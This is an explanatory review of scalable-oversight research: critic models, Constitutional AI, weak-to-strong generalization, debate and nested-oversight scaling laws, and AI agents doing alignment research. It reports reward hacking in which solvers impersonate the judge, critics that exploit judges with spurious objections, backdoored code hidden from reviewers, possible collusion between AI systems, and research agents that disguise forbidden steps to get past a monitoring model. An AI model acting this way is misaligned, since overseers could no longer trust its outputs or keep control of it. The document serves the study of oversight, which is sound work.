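McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had marked as flawless, most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors agreed 24 per cent of the time that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who looked at "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6 per cent of the time. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of reading a critique, because the critic also chose which answers the contractors rechecked. It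 does suggest that a critic can direct scarce human attention to answers that are more likely to have serious problems.

The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false claims, and the researchers didn't know which balance would produce the best training data. Contractors who started from the critic's draft often deleted comments they didn't believe. They caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false claims, though more than contractors working without the critic. They still had to decide which of the critic's claims were true, which gets harder as the claims become more obscure.

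McAleese and colleagues tested mostly short programs and no bugs spread across many lines, so their results don't cover faults like the missing permission check, which involves two distant parts of a long program. Because of the cost, they didn't train a new code-writing model on ratings made with the critic's help. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but noted that a critic could add its own consistent biases to the ratings.

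### Written principles

With critic models, a person still rates each answer. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels of harm with a short list of written principles, the "constitution". The model uses these principles to criticize and revise its own answers, and a rating model then applies them during training from AI feedback.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels of harm. The researchers also wanted an assistant that would explain its objections to a harmful request instead of evading it, and whose objectives they could change without collecting new labels. People still write the principles, and the method begins with a phase of human feedback training.

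This works if the model understands the principles as intended and can tell when an answer violates one. A principle can require code to protect customers' files, but it won't help the model notice that part 7 and part 12 each rely on the other to do the check. Written principles make a developer's values explicit, and outsiders can read and criticize them. But to find out how a model applied them over many thousands of comparisons, someone has to examine the comparisons.

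### Learning more than the supervisor knows

All these methods try to improve the feedback that a model receives. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked how well a strong model can do when the feedback stays poor. They hoped that the model could draw on what it had already learned. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably has some internal sense of whether code does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor's labels only have to show it which knowledge is relevant, and they might do that even if many of them are wrong.

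The experiment uses a small model in place of the human supervisor:

1. Researchers train the small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels are wrong.
2. They train a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct answers, and its score serves as the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered is then

(student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score)

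If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the ceiling 80, the student has recovered (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 50 per cent of the gap, but still gets three answers in ten wrong. Scores of 60, 61 and 62 would also give 50 per cent, so the figure means little without the scores. Calculating it also requires correct answers, which nobody would have for a task beyond human ability.

The original experiments, from 2023, used models in the GPT-4 family. On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors but sometimes more than 40 per cent when the two models were closer in size. When students had to predict which ChatGPT answers people preferred, they usually recovered only about 10 per cent.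 Reward models make this kind of prediction in human feedback training, so the method did worst on the task closest to its intended use.

Burns and colleagues found ways to improve each result, but none that worked everywhere. For the language benchmarks, they changed the training objective to reinforce the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. In chess, they improved results by training models of intermediate size in sequence, each labelling examples for the next. For preferences, extra training on the text of the conversations, without the human rankings, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

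### When and why the effect occurs

Two theoretical papers from 2026 explain the effect in simplified models. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that it depends on pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of data. They represent what the student has learned and the truth about the task as two directions in a high-dimensional space. A random starting direction is almost at right angles to the truth, and on hard tasks the student then makes essentially no progress, even with correct labels. Pre-training turns the student's direction far enough towards the truth for the weak labels to help.

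Let D be the distance between the student and the truth. Once the student is close enough, the paper proves that the pull of the weak labels towards the truth is at least

μD² − φD

where μ describes how strongly correct labels would pull the student in and φ is a limit on the supervisor's bias. This is positive only if D is greater than φ/μ. If φ/μ is 0.1, for example, the weak labels reliably bring the student closer until it is 0.1 away, and after that they may push it in either direction. The student therefore improves at first and then stalls at a level that depends on the supervisor's errors.

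The proof guarantees this only for students that start very close to the truth, within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees in the three cases the paper works out. In simulations, the effect appeared for students that started as far as about 50 degrees away. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of versions of the Pythia and OLMo language models, saved at different stages of pre-training. Students from early in pre-training failed to outperform their supervisors, but after a fairly abrupt transition they began to succeed. Other theorists have produced the effect without pre-training under special conditions, so the paper's claim is about how it arises in language models.

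In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) study a small neural network whose pre-training has narrowed down where the right feature lies without identifying it. They prove that the network can learn the feature from weak labels, and that the amount of data required depends on the size of the remaining search region. If pre-training has narrowed 10,000 dimensions to 100, the requirement scales with 100¹·⁵, or 1,000, ignoring constants and slower-growing factors. The network also keeps its other abilities if enough of it is devoted to them, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can erase abilities related to the new task.

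This supports the idea that weak labels draw out knowledge the student already has. But Awano and Suzuki confirmed their results only on synthetic data, and their theorem requires a supervisor that is already quite accurate. With 100 dimensions to search, the supervisor's error can be no more than about a tenth. People supervising a much more capable system might be much less accurate than that.

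### Will the student copy its supervisor's errors?

The main objection to weak-to-strong generalization is that the student may learn to predict what its supervisor would say, because training rewards it for matching the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that, with unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would copy all the supervisor's mistakes and recover none of the performance gap.

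They saw signs of this in their experiments. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. But the researchers needed the correct answers to know when to stop.

In reply, they point out that larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though the larger ones had more capacity to memorize those mistakes. Reinforcing the student's confidence in its own predictions reduced the copying further. Some mistakes may be hard for another model to imitate, which would help explain why the student learned the task instead.

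Human mistakes could be easier to imitate than those of small models. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and future models will probably be very good at predicting human judgements. Raters who prefer Program B because of its clear explanation make a mistake with a simple pattern, and a student could learn that pattern instead of which programs work. Burns and colleagues accept that, for this reason, using small models as supervisors may make their results look too good.

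They raise a similar doubt about what the student already knows. Pre-training data may contain answers to many of the test questions, or to similar ones, whereas nobody will have written down the answers to problems beyond human ability. As a partial check, they had AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, label pictures for stronger models that had learned from images without any labels. The students did much better than AlexNet, so a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen labelled examples beforehand. The check doesn't address the worry about human mistakes, since the students hadn't learned to predict AlexNet's errors.

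Developers could combine the approaches by using critics to correct some of the raters' labels before a student learns from them. Burns and colleagues call their method complementary to scalable oversight for this reason. Any mistakes that the critics and raters share would remain in the labels, and the student could learn them too if they follow a simple pattern.

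## What have experiments with scalable oversight found?

An experiment on scalable oversight needs supervisors who know less than the model, but researchers also need a way to check whether those supervisors reached the right answer. A design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues developed the following year, provides both. The model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts use the model to answer questions they couldn't answer reliably by themselves, and the experts supply the reference answers at the end. In the earlier medical example, doctors would grade the advice that the non-experts settled on. The closer the non-experts come to the doctors' standard, the better the oversight method.

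Experts are expensive, so researchers often use substitutes. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes a common setup that uses stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. A judge who hasn't read the story takes the role of the non-expert, and someone who has read it takes the role of the expert. Other experiments use a weak AI model as the judge and an answer key instead of experts.

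Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer without an opponent. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training from human feedback. In the story experiments, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

### Early results with and without a hidden text

Two papers from 2024 reached different conclusions about debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a story but hid it from the judge, and debate improved the judge's verdicts. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues included tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Without a hidden text, debate offered little benefit over letting the judge answer alone, and it could lower accuracy when the judge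 was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model, according to the summary of Kenton's results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

The honest debater's job is easier when the judge cannot read the text, because quoting the decisive sentence may be enough. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks once the judge can read it. Some of the early gain therefore probably came from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge reason about it. A person overseeing a much more capable system may have all the evidence and still be unable to follow it.

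In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about long texts. AI judges answered more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. Training consultants to persuade a judge had no such benefit.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested debate with nothing hidden from the judge. A proposer model solved a problem, a critic played by the same model agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave its reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. This is a tougher comparison than in the story experiments, because the consultant is never assigned an answer to defend.

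The tasks were 976 programming contest problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the solution itself.

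| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked the solution, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% and 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% and 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% and 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% and 31% |
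| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% and 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, and the changes in the other two could easily be due to chance. The gain depends on the judge's instructions. In the first pairing, a simpler prompt cut the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3.

Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings without a gain, critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the critic could do little to improve the judge's accuracy.

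The judges also differed in how they treated the critic. Suppose a critic says that a program for finding the largest number in a list fails on −5 and −2. A judge can run through the program with those numbers, or it can just record that the critic disagrees with the proposer. The judges that gained nothing just recorded the disagreement much more often, and they became less likely to check the solution at all once a critic had spoken.

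A judge can be good at checking without being good at solving. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles alone and still benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59 per cent of the programming problems and did not. But the two conditions failed together in the experiment's five pairings, so it can't separate them. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports gains in mathematics as well, again only for judges above some threshold of capability.

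A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 can make debate look better than it is. Suppose half of the solutions are correct. A judge that approves half of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that approves 90 per cent at random has a macro-F1 of about 0.40, even though both are right half the time. Consultancy does make judges more likely to approve solutions, so some of debate's advantage could come from this difference in approval rates.

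In the three successful pairings, judges wrongly approved 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the bad solutions, while wrongly rejecting about the same share of good ones. This suggests that greater scepticism isn't the whole explanation, since judges that had only become more sceptical would have rejected more good solutions too. The type of error also matters for training, because approving a bad solution rewards the model for flawed work, whereas rejecting a good one only withholds a reward.

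Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Judges who read the later rebuttals reached the same verdict as judges who didn't in 94 to 99 per cent of cases, so a developer who wants only one label per answer could stop after a single critique. The same commenter said that a critic who is free to agree is more like an extra grader than an opponent. That is a reasonable description of the experiment, which didn't test how a judge copes with a critic that gains from misleading it.

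### Debate during training

A model in training adapts to its judge, so a method that improves verdicts on finished answers may still fail once the model starts learning from those verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems in three ways:

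- **AI feedback training.** The model writes a solution, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges it eight times. The reward is the share of the eight verdicts that approve it.
- **Debate.** Before the judge votes, a second copy of the model criticizes the solution. If six of the eight verdicts approve, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model learns both roles.
- **Answer key.** The model earns a reward when its final answer matches the known one. This version supplies the ceiling.

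In the first two versions, the researchers used the answer key only to measure progress. The judge itself could solve 66.7 per cent of the held-out problems. The model started slightly below that score and soon exceeded it.

When the model was trained with a judge but no critic, it began reward hacking. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to add commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic, which appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training. The judge's assessments also became more superficial, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, these tricks didn't become dominant. The judge could distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

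Peak accuracy was 72.63 per cent without debate, 74.74 with it and 77.30 with the answer key. By the measure used for weak-to-strong generalization, debate recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 0.45

or about 45 per cent of the gap. In absolute terms this is a gain of two percentage points, from four training runs with debate, three without and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate's peak was really higher. They also warn that this is overconfident, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as if they were independent.

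They consider it more important that accuracy lasted, since a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

### Why the critics needed a word limit

These results depended on limiting how much the critic could write. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and penalized critics for exceeding them. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favor whoever wrote more. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy collapsed in those runs. The team now thinks a critic trained this way will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

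Even the restrained critics behaved badly. They were instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but they were rewarded for every rejection. Early in training they often conceded that a solution was right, and by the end they rarely did. They wrote in bold and capitals and complained about the wording of problems, although they also found steps that the solver had skipped. Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate some of this because after training they discard the critic and keep only the solver's first answer. They worry that a short word limit may also cut out good critiques, since a subtle mistake can take more than 150 words to explain.

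Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 and were more worried about the judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate at mathematics, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, so reward hacking got worse during training.

Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Wells and colleagues allowed much longer critiques, and the DeepMind team saw the same kind of exploitation when its own critics had no length limit. Wells and colleagues also used easier problems. Their starting model could already solve most of them, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is why they restricted how long it could reason. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find, so its best chance of winning is to invent some. The DeepMind experiment also used more capable models and updated all of their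 parameters. Nobody has yet tested these differences one at a time, but the results partly agree. Both teams saw solvers improve, and both saw critics exploit the judge when critiques could be long.

### How much the judge and the critic matter

Kenton and colleagues also ran the experiment with a weaker judge, which had to answer in under fifty words and couldn't reason beforehand. Reward hacking came faster with this judge, but letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy nearly to the level the normal judge had achieved without replies. Replies made no difference with the normal judge, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals add little when the judge can check a critique for itself. However, the solver resorted to capital letters and accusations against the critic in its replies.

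In another test, the researchers rewarded the critic according to the answer key, so it gained nothing by misleading anyone. It learned to recognize wrong solutions reasonably well. But when its reward depended on persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely, or too erratically, for the critic to learn from them. Elasky and colleagues' gpt-oss judge also limited the critic, since a critic's knowledge is of little use if the judge doesn't act on it.

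It is unclear whether the critic has to be trained. In the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, critics that didn't learn alongside the solver did no better than having no critic. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found otherwise in *Debate With Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, which imitated training with less compute. They generated up to 20 solutions to each of ten programming questions and kept the one the judge rated highest. With no critic, choosing from more solutions raised the approval rate but lowered accuracy. A critic removed this effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Selecting the best critiques as well brought only small gains, which could have been due to chance. The experiment used ten questions and no actual training, so it is too limited to overturn the DeepMind result.

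Two other attempts to protect the judge made matters worse. The DeepMind team asked the judge to choose between two solutions, hoping that seeing a correct one would help it spot a wrong one, but the model learned to exploit the judge faster. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps also lowered accuracy.

The team also noticed that tricks that work on a judge carry over easily to new problems. An appeal to authority may persuade the judge on any question, whereas skill in geometry doesn't help with number theory. When the researchers cut the number of training problems to a fifth, the model learned sooner how to earn the judge's approval, and its mathematical skill generalized worse.

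### People as judges

Carro and colleagues (October 2026) compared human and AI judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the true statement was that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it concentrated on exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words.

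The 507 participants were split across five conditions. About half in each condition began with a mistaken belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Participants chose a statement before and after hearing the arguments. Among people who judged a debate alone and answered the same question before and after, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a change unlikely to be due to chance. In the consultancy condition, accuracy did not really change, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

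The comparison favours debate, but the two groups started ten points apart, and the one that started lower had more room to improve. Random guessing would get half the answers right, so 57.6 per cent is still a modest level of accuracy. Across this condition and one in which people went on to discuss their verdicts, judges who rated their confidence after the debate at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of all judges.

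Combining verdicts also helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers in votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. People who had read the debate gained nothing more by discussing it with each other. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use human judges, because independent votes are easier to collect than group discussions.

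AI judges didn't consistently gain from reading the debates. With no beliefs planted beforehand, GPT-5.2 rose from about 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, though that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. When the researchers instructed judges to hold a general belief, which was false in half the cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by ten points and GPT-5.2 hardly changed.

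Claude Sonnet 4 was still right far more often after its decline than the human participants were after their improvement, although the paper's title could give the impression that people ended up as the better judges. Carro and colleagues think the larger models had probably seen the facts in their training data, so debate gave them little new information, while the people didn't have that advantage. The experiment therefore compares judges who lacked information with judges who mostly had it, and Khan's and Kenton's 2024 papers had already suggested that this difference affects whether debate helps.

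Discussion among panels of AI judges had mixed effects on their accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority, and did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. But in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent.

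These debaters hadn't been trained to exploit human weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested 369 people on debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge. Changes in rhetorical style moved people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

### Letting the two sides agree

If arguing to win encourages misleading arguments, it might be better to have the AI systems resolve their disagreements instead. Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested this on difficult exam questions in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026). Two models that had given different answers looked for the exact point of disagreement, examined the evidence and could adopt each other's answer. After reading the discussion, a weaker judge was right 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per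 cent after a standard debate in which neither side could change its answer.

For example, suppose the models disagree on 100 questions, and one of them is right each time. In a debate they never agree, so a judge too weak to follow the arguments guesses and gets about 50 right. If the models discuss the questions instead, they might agree on the correct answer to 50 and the wrong answer to 20, leaving 30 for the judge to guess. A judge that accepts whatever they agree on gets those 50 right plus about 15 of its guesses, for a total of about 65. Most of the improvement comes from the models, and the judge is less of a check on them because it can do little about the 20 questions on which they agree on a wrong answer.

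Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they consider only questions on which the models initially disagree and at least one is right. The result is useful for two honest systems with different knowledge, but it doesn't remove the risk of collusion, which was the reason for making debate adversarial. The standard debate in this experiment was also a weak baseline, because it forced one model to keep defending a wrong answer after hearing a good objection. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, let the critic agree.

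### Short tasks with known answers

Contest mathematics, programming problems, grid puzzles, exam questions and detective stories all have answers that the researchers know in advance, and a judge can review a whole attempt in one sitting. Without these features, the researchers couldn't have measured reward hacking as it happened. But many of the tasks for which developers want scalable oversight have no answer known in advance, and a judge can't review a whole attempt at them in one sitting.

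Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that an AI agent's record of a single task can run to millions of tokens. A critic would have to find the flaw in such a record and then explain it to a judge who can't read the rest. None of these experiments tested whether a critic can do this. It is also uncertain whether one short critique would still be enough for a fault like the missing permission check.

Other tasks have no answer key because people disagree about what a good result is, such as whether code is easy to maintain or an experiment is worth running. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning on these tasks. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with a weak judge and using a stronger AI judge in place of correct answers. Researchers could then see whether debate makes the two judges agree more, but not whether both are making the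 same mistake.

It is also unknown how well people would judge debates between models trained at length to convince them. The DeepMind team trained its debaters against an AI judge, and Carro and colleagues showed people debates between models that had not been trained to persuade. The shift caused by rhetorical style is a reason to test this.

Experiments have tested scalable oversight only mildly against deliberate deception. Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers, but it soon learned during training to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. A model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might not stop so readily. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that already misaligned systems could easily collude to fool the judge. They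 therefore propose starting debate training while the models are still unlikely to collude.

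## Does oversight hold as the capability gap grows?

The experiments so far paired particular judges with particular models. But models are improving faster than people, so a method that works now could fail a few generations later. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how quickly the chance of successful oversight falls as the overseer drops further behind the model in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

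Researchers wanted to quantify the risk that scalable oversight fails, because other dangerous technologies have numerical safety limits. They note that American standards limit aircraft to fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours and nuclear reactors to less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Nobody could say how far scalable oversight was from meeting comparable limits.

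### Rating both sides

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game that either the overseer or the overseen system wins. They rate the players with Elo scores, which chess players use to compare their strength. If the overseer's score is O and the system's is S, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

An overseer has a 50 per cent chance of winning when the scores are equal, about 9 per cent when it is 400 points behind, and about 91 per cent when it is 400 points ahead.

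Each model has a general score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. It also has two scores for each game, one for playing the overseer and one for playing the system. The researchers expected that as general ability increases, skill at a game would stay flat, then rise, then level off. A model too weak to play gains nothing from a small improvement, and a model that already plays perfectly has nothing left to gain. They first tested this on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, and the models' scores roughly followed the expected pattern.

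The slope of the rising part matters most for oversight. A slope of 0.5 means 100 extra points of general ability bring 50 extra points of skill at the game. If the slope is steeper for systems than for overseers, the systems gain more skill even when both sides improve equally in general ability.

The researchers had up to 14 language models play four games: Mafia, a party game with hidden roles; debate; Backdoor Code, a game about reviewing software; and Wargames, a simulation set at a fictional AI company.

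| Game | What happened as models became more capable | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improved, debaters' scores stayed flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improved, systems faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseers improved, systems hardly changed | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, so at this gap the judge contributes almost nothing. The flat line for debaters is more encouraging because it means judges didn't become easier to fool as the debaters improved.

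The steep slope for Backdoor Code is less alarming than it looks, because it reflects programming ability more than skill at concealment. More capable models more often produced a hidden flaw that worked, but their working flaws were no more likely to get past the reviewer. Wargames has the lowest success rate even though more capable systems did barely better at it, so the problem there was probably that weak overseers played badly.

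The percentages are less reliable than the trends. The models' general scores ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were 400 points apart, and the estimates extend the fitted lines beyond the data. They also assume that neither side reaches a ceiling. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, which is far behind current frontier models. The researchers told models to act against their overseers instead of training them to do so, and a model that has learned to deceive might play differently.

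### Supervising in stages

Developers might cross a large capability gap in several small steps. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of an even stronger one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Recursive reward modelling, in which each agent helps people rate the next, has the same structure.

The numbers in this illustration are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The final system is 800 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability. The game gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable system. For both sides, each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game.

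If the developers divide the gap into n equal steps, each system is 800/n points more capable than its overseer. After subtracting the overseer's advantage, the system leads by 800/n − 400 points in the game. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of success overall is

p(n) = [1 ÷ (1 + 10^((800/n − 400)/400))]ⁿ

| Steps | System's lead in each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all steps succeed |
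|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | −200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | −300 | 85% | 27% |
| 20 | −360 | 89% | 9% |

Smaller steps make each check easier, and up to four steps, this more than makes up for the additional checks. Beyond that, each step still adds a chance of failure, but the checks can't get much easier, because even an overseer facing a system no more capable than itself wins only 91 per cent of the time. With eight steps, the overseer has an 85 per cent chance of winning each game but only a 27 per cent chance of winning all eight. With twenty steps, the overall chance of success is about the same as with a single step.

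The result depends heavily on the overseer's advantage. Without it, the chance of success in this example is about 1 per cent with one step of oversight and 0.8 per cent with two. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when both sides gain equally from capability and neither has an advantage at equal ability. Nested oversight can therefore use an advantage that overseers already have, but it can't create one.

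In the actual games the slopes differ, which changes the best number of steps. In Mafia, debate and Wargames, overseers gain more from capability than systems do, so the best number rises as the gap widens. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, but a single step is best beyond that range because systems gain more from capability than overseers do. The estimates for the 400-point gap already assume the best number of steps, and success generally becomes even less likely at larger gaps.

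The calculation also oversimplifies staged oversight by multiplying the chances for each step as if the steps were independent. In practice, a small fault in one overseer could make the next check less reliable, or a later overseer could catch a fault that an earlier one missed. The researchers tested only single steps and never trained one model under another's supervision. Winning a game shows that an overseer stopped one attempt to evade its oversight, but a developer would want stronger evidence before putting the overseen model in charge of a third.

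A developer would also have to repeat the process for new systems. Suppose each monthly round of nested oversight has a 99 per cent chance of success, and a single failure means permanent loss of control. The chance of having avoided failure falls to one half after 69 months, or less than six years. Engels and colleagues call this period the control half-life. It gets longer if oversight becomes more reliable or if developers build new systems less often.

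### AI systems as alignment researchers

Better methods could give overseers a larger advantage, but people have to invent and test those methods while models keep improving. Some developers hope that AI systems will take over part of this research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a limited version of this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026).

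They gave AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the job of correcting ten known failures in small language models. The failures included deception, reward hacking, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs and following harmful instructions hidden in documents. For each failure, the procedure was as follows:

1. Several agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five research agents worked in parallel. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
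3. A monitoring model read the code and rejected forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks.
5. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The researchers scored each method by the share of the distance it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. They combined the scores across benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

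For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method improved on the untrained model in a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had worked on. This is good evidence that the agents had changed the models' behaviour and hadn't just found ways to pass particular tests.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

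The people had only one attempt, though, and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed. The agents' best method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150 attempts. Some of those attempts will have scored well by luck, which inflates the top score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's other abilities, and a second attempt might have fixed that. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't consider it a direct comparison.

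They propose a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find. This is attractive because an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the human researchers received $150. Another result suggests that people may have less to add at the start of the search. Thirty new runs that began from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

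### What the agents could not do

All of this worked because the researchers could measure success. The ten failures were already well known, and each had public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to judge, such as scalable oversight itself. An agent that proposes a new debate protocol for superhuman systems has no benchmark to improve on.

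In a 2026 paper cited by Chen and colleagues, Aleksandr Bowkis and three co-authors argue that automated research can be dangerous on tasks like these, because flawed human judgement could let the agents' errors through. Those errors would then end up in the methods people rely on to catch mistakes.

Measurement could also become too slow. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took only half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only when a model works by itself for days, and testing a correction could then take many long runs. Chen and colleagues worry that in that case alignment research would improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get. They didn't test whether their corrections survive extensive further training on other tasks.

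The team also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Some agents disguised a forbidden step so that the reviewing model would approve it. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating it had detected. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the checks relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, where they stated their plans openly.

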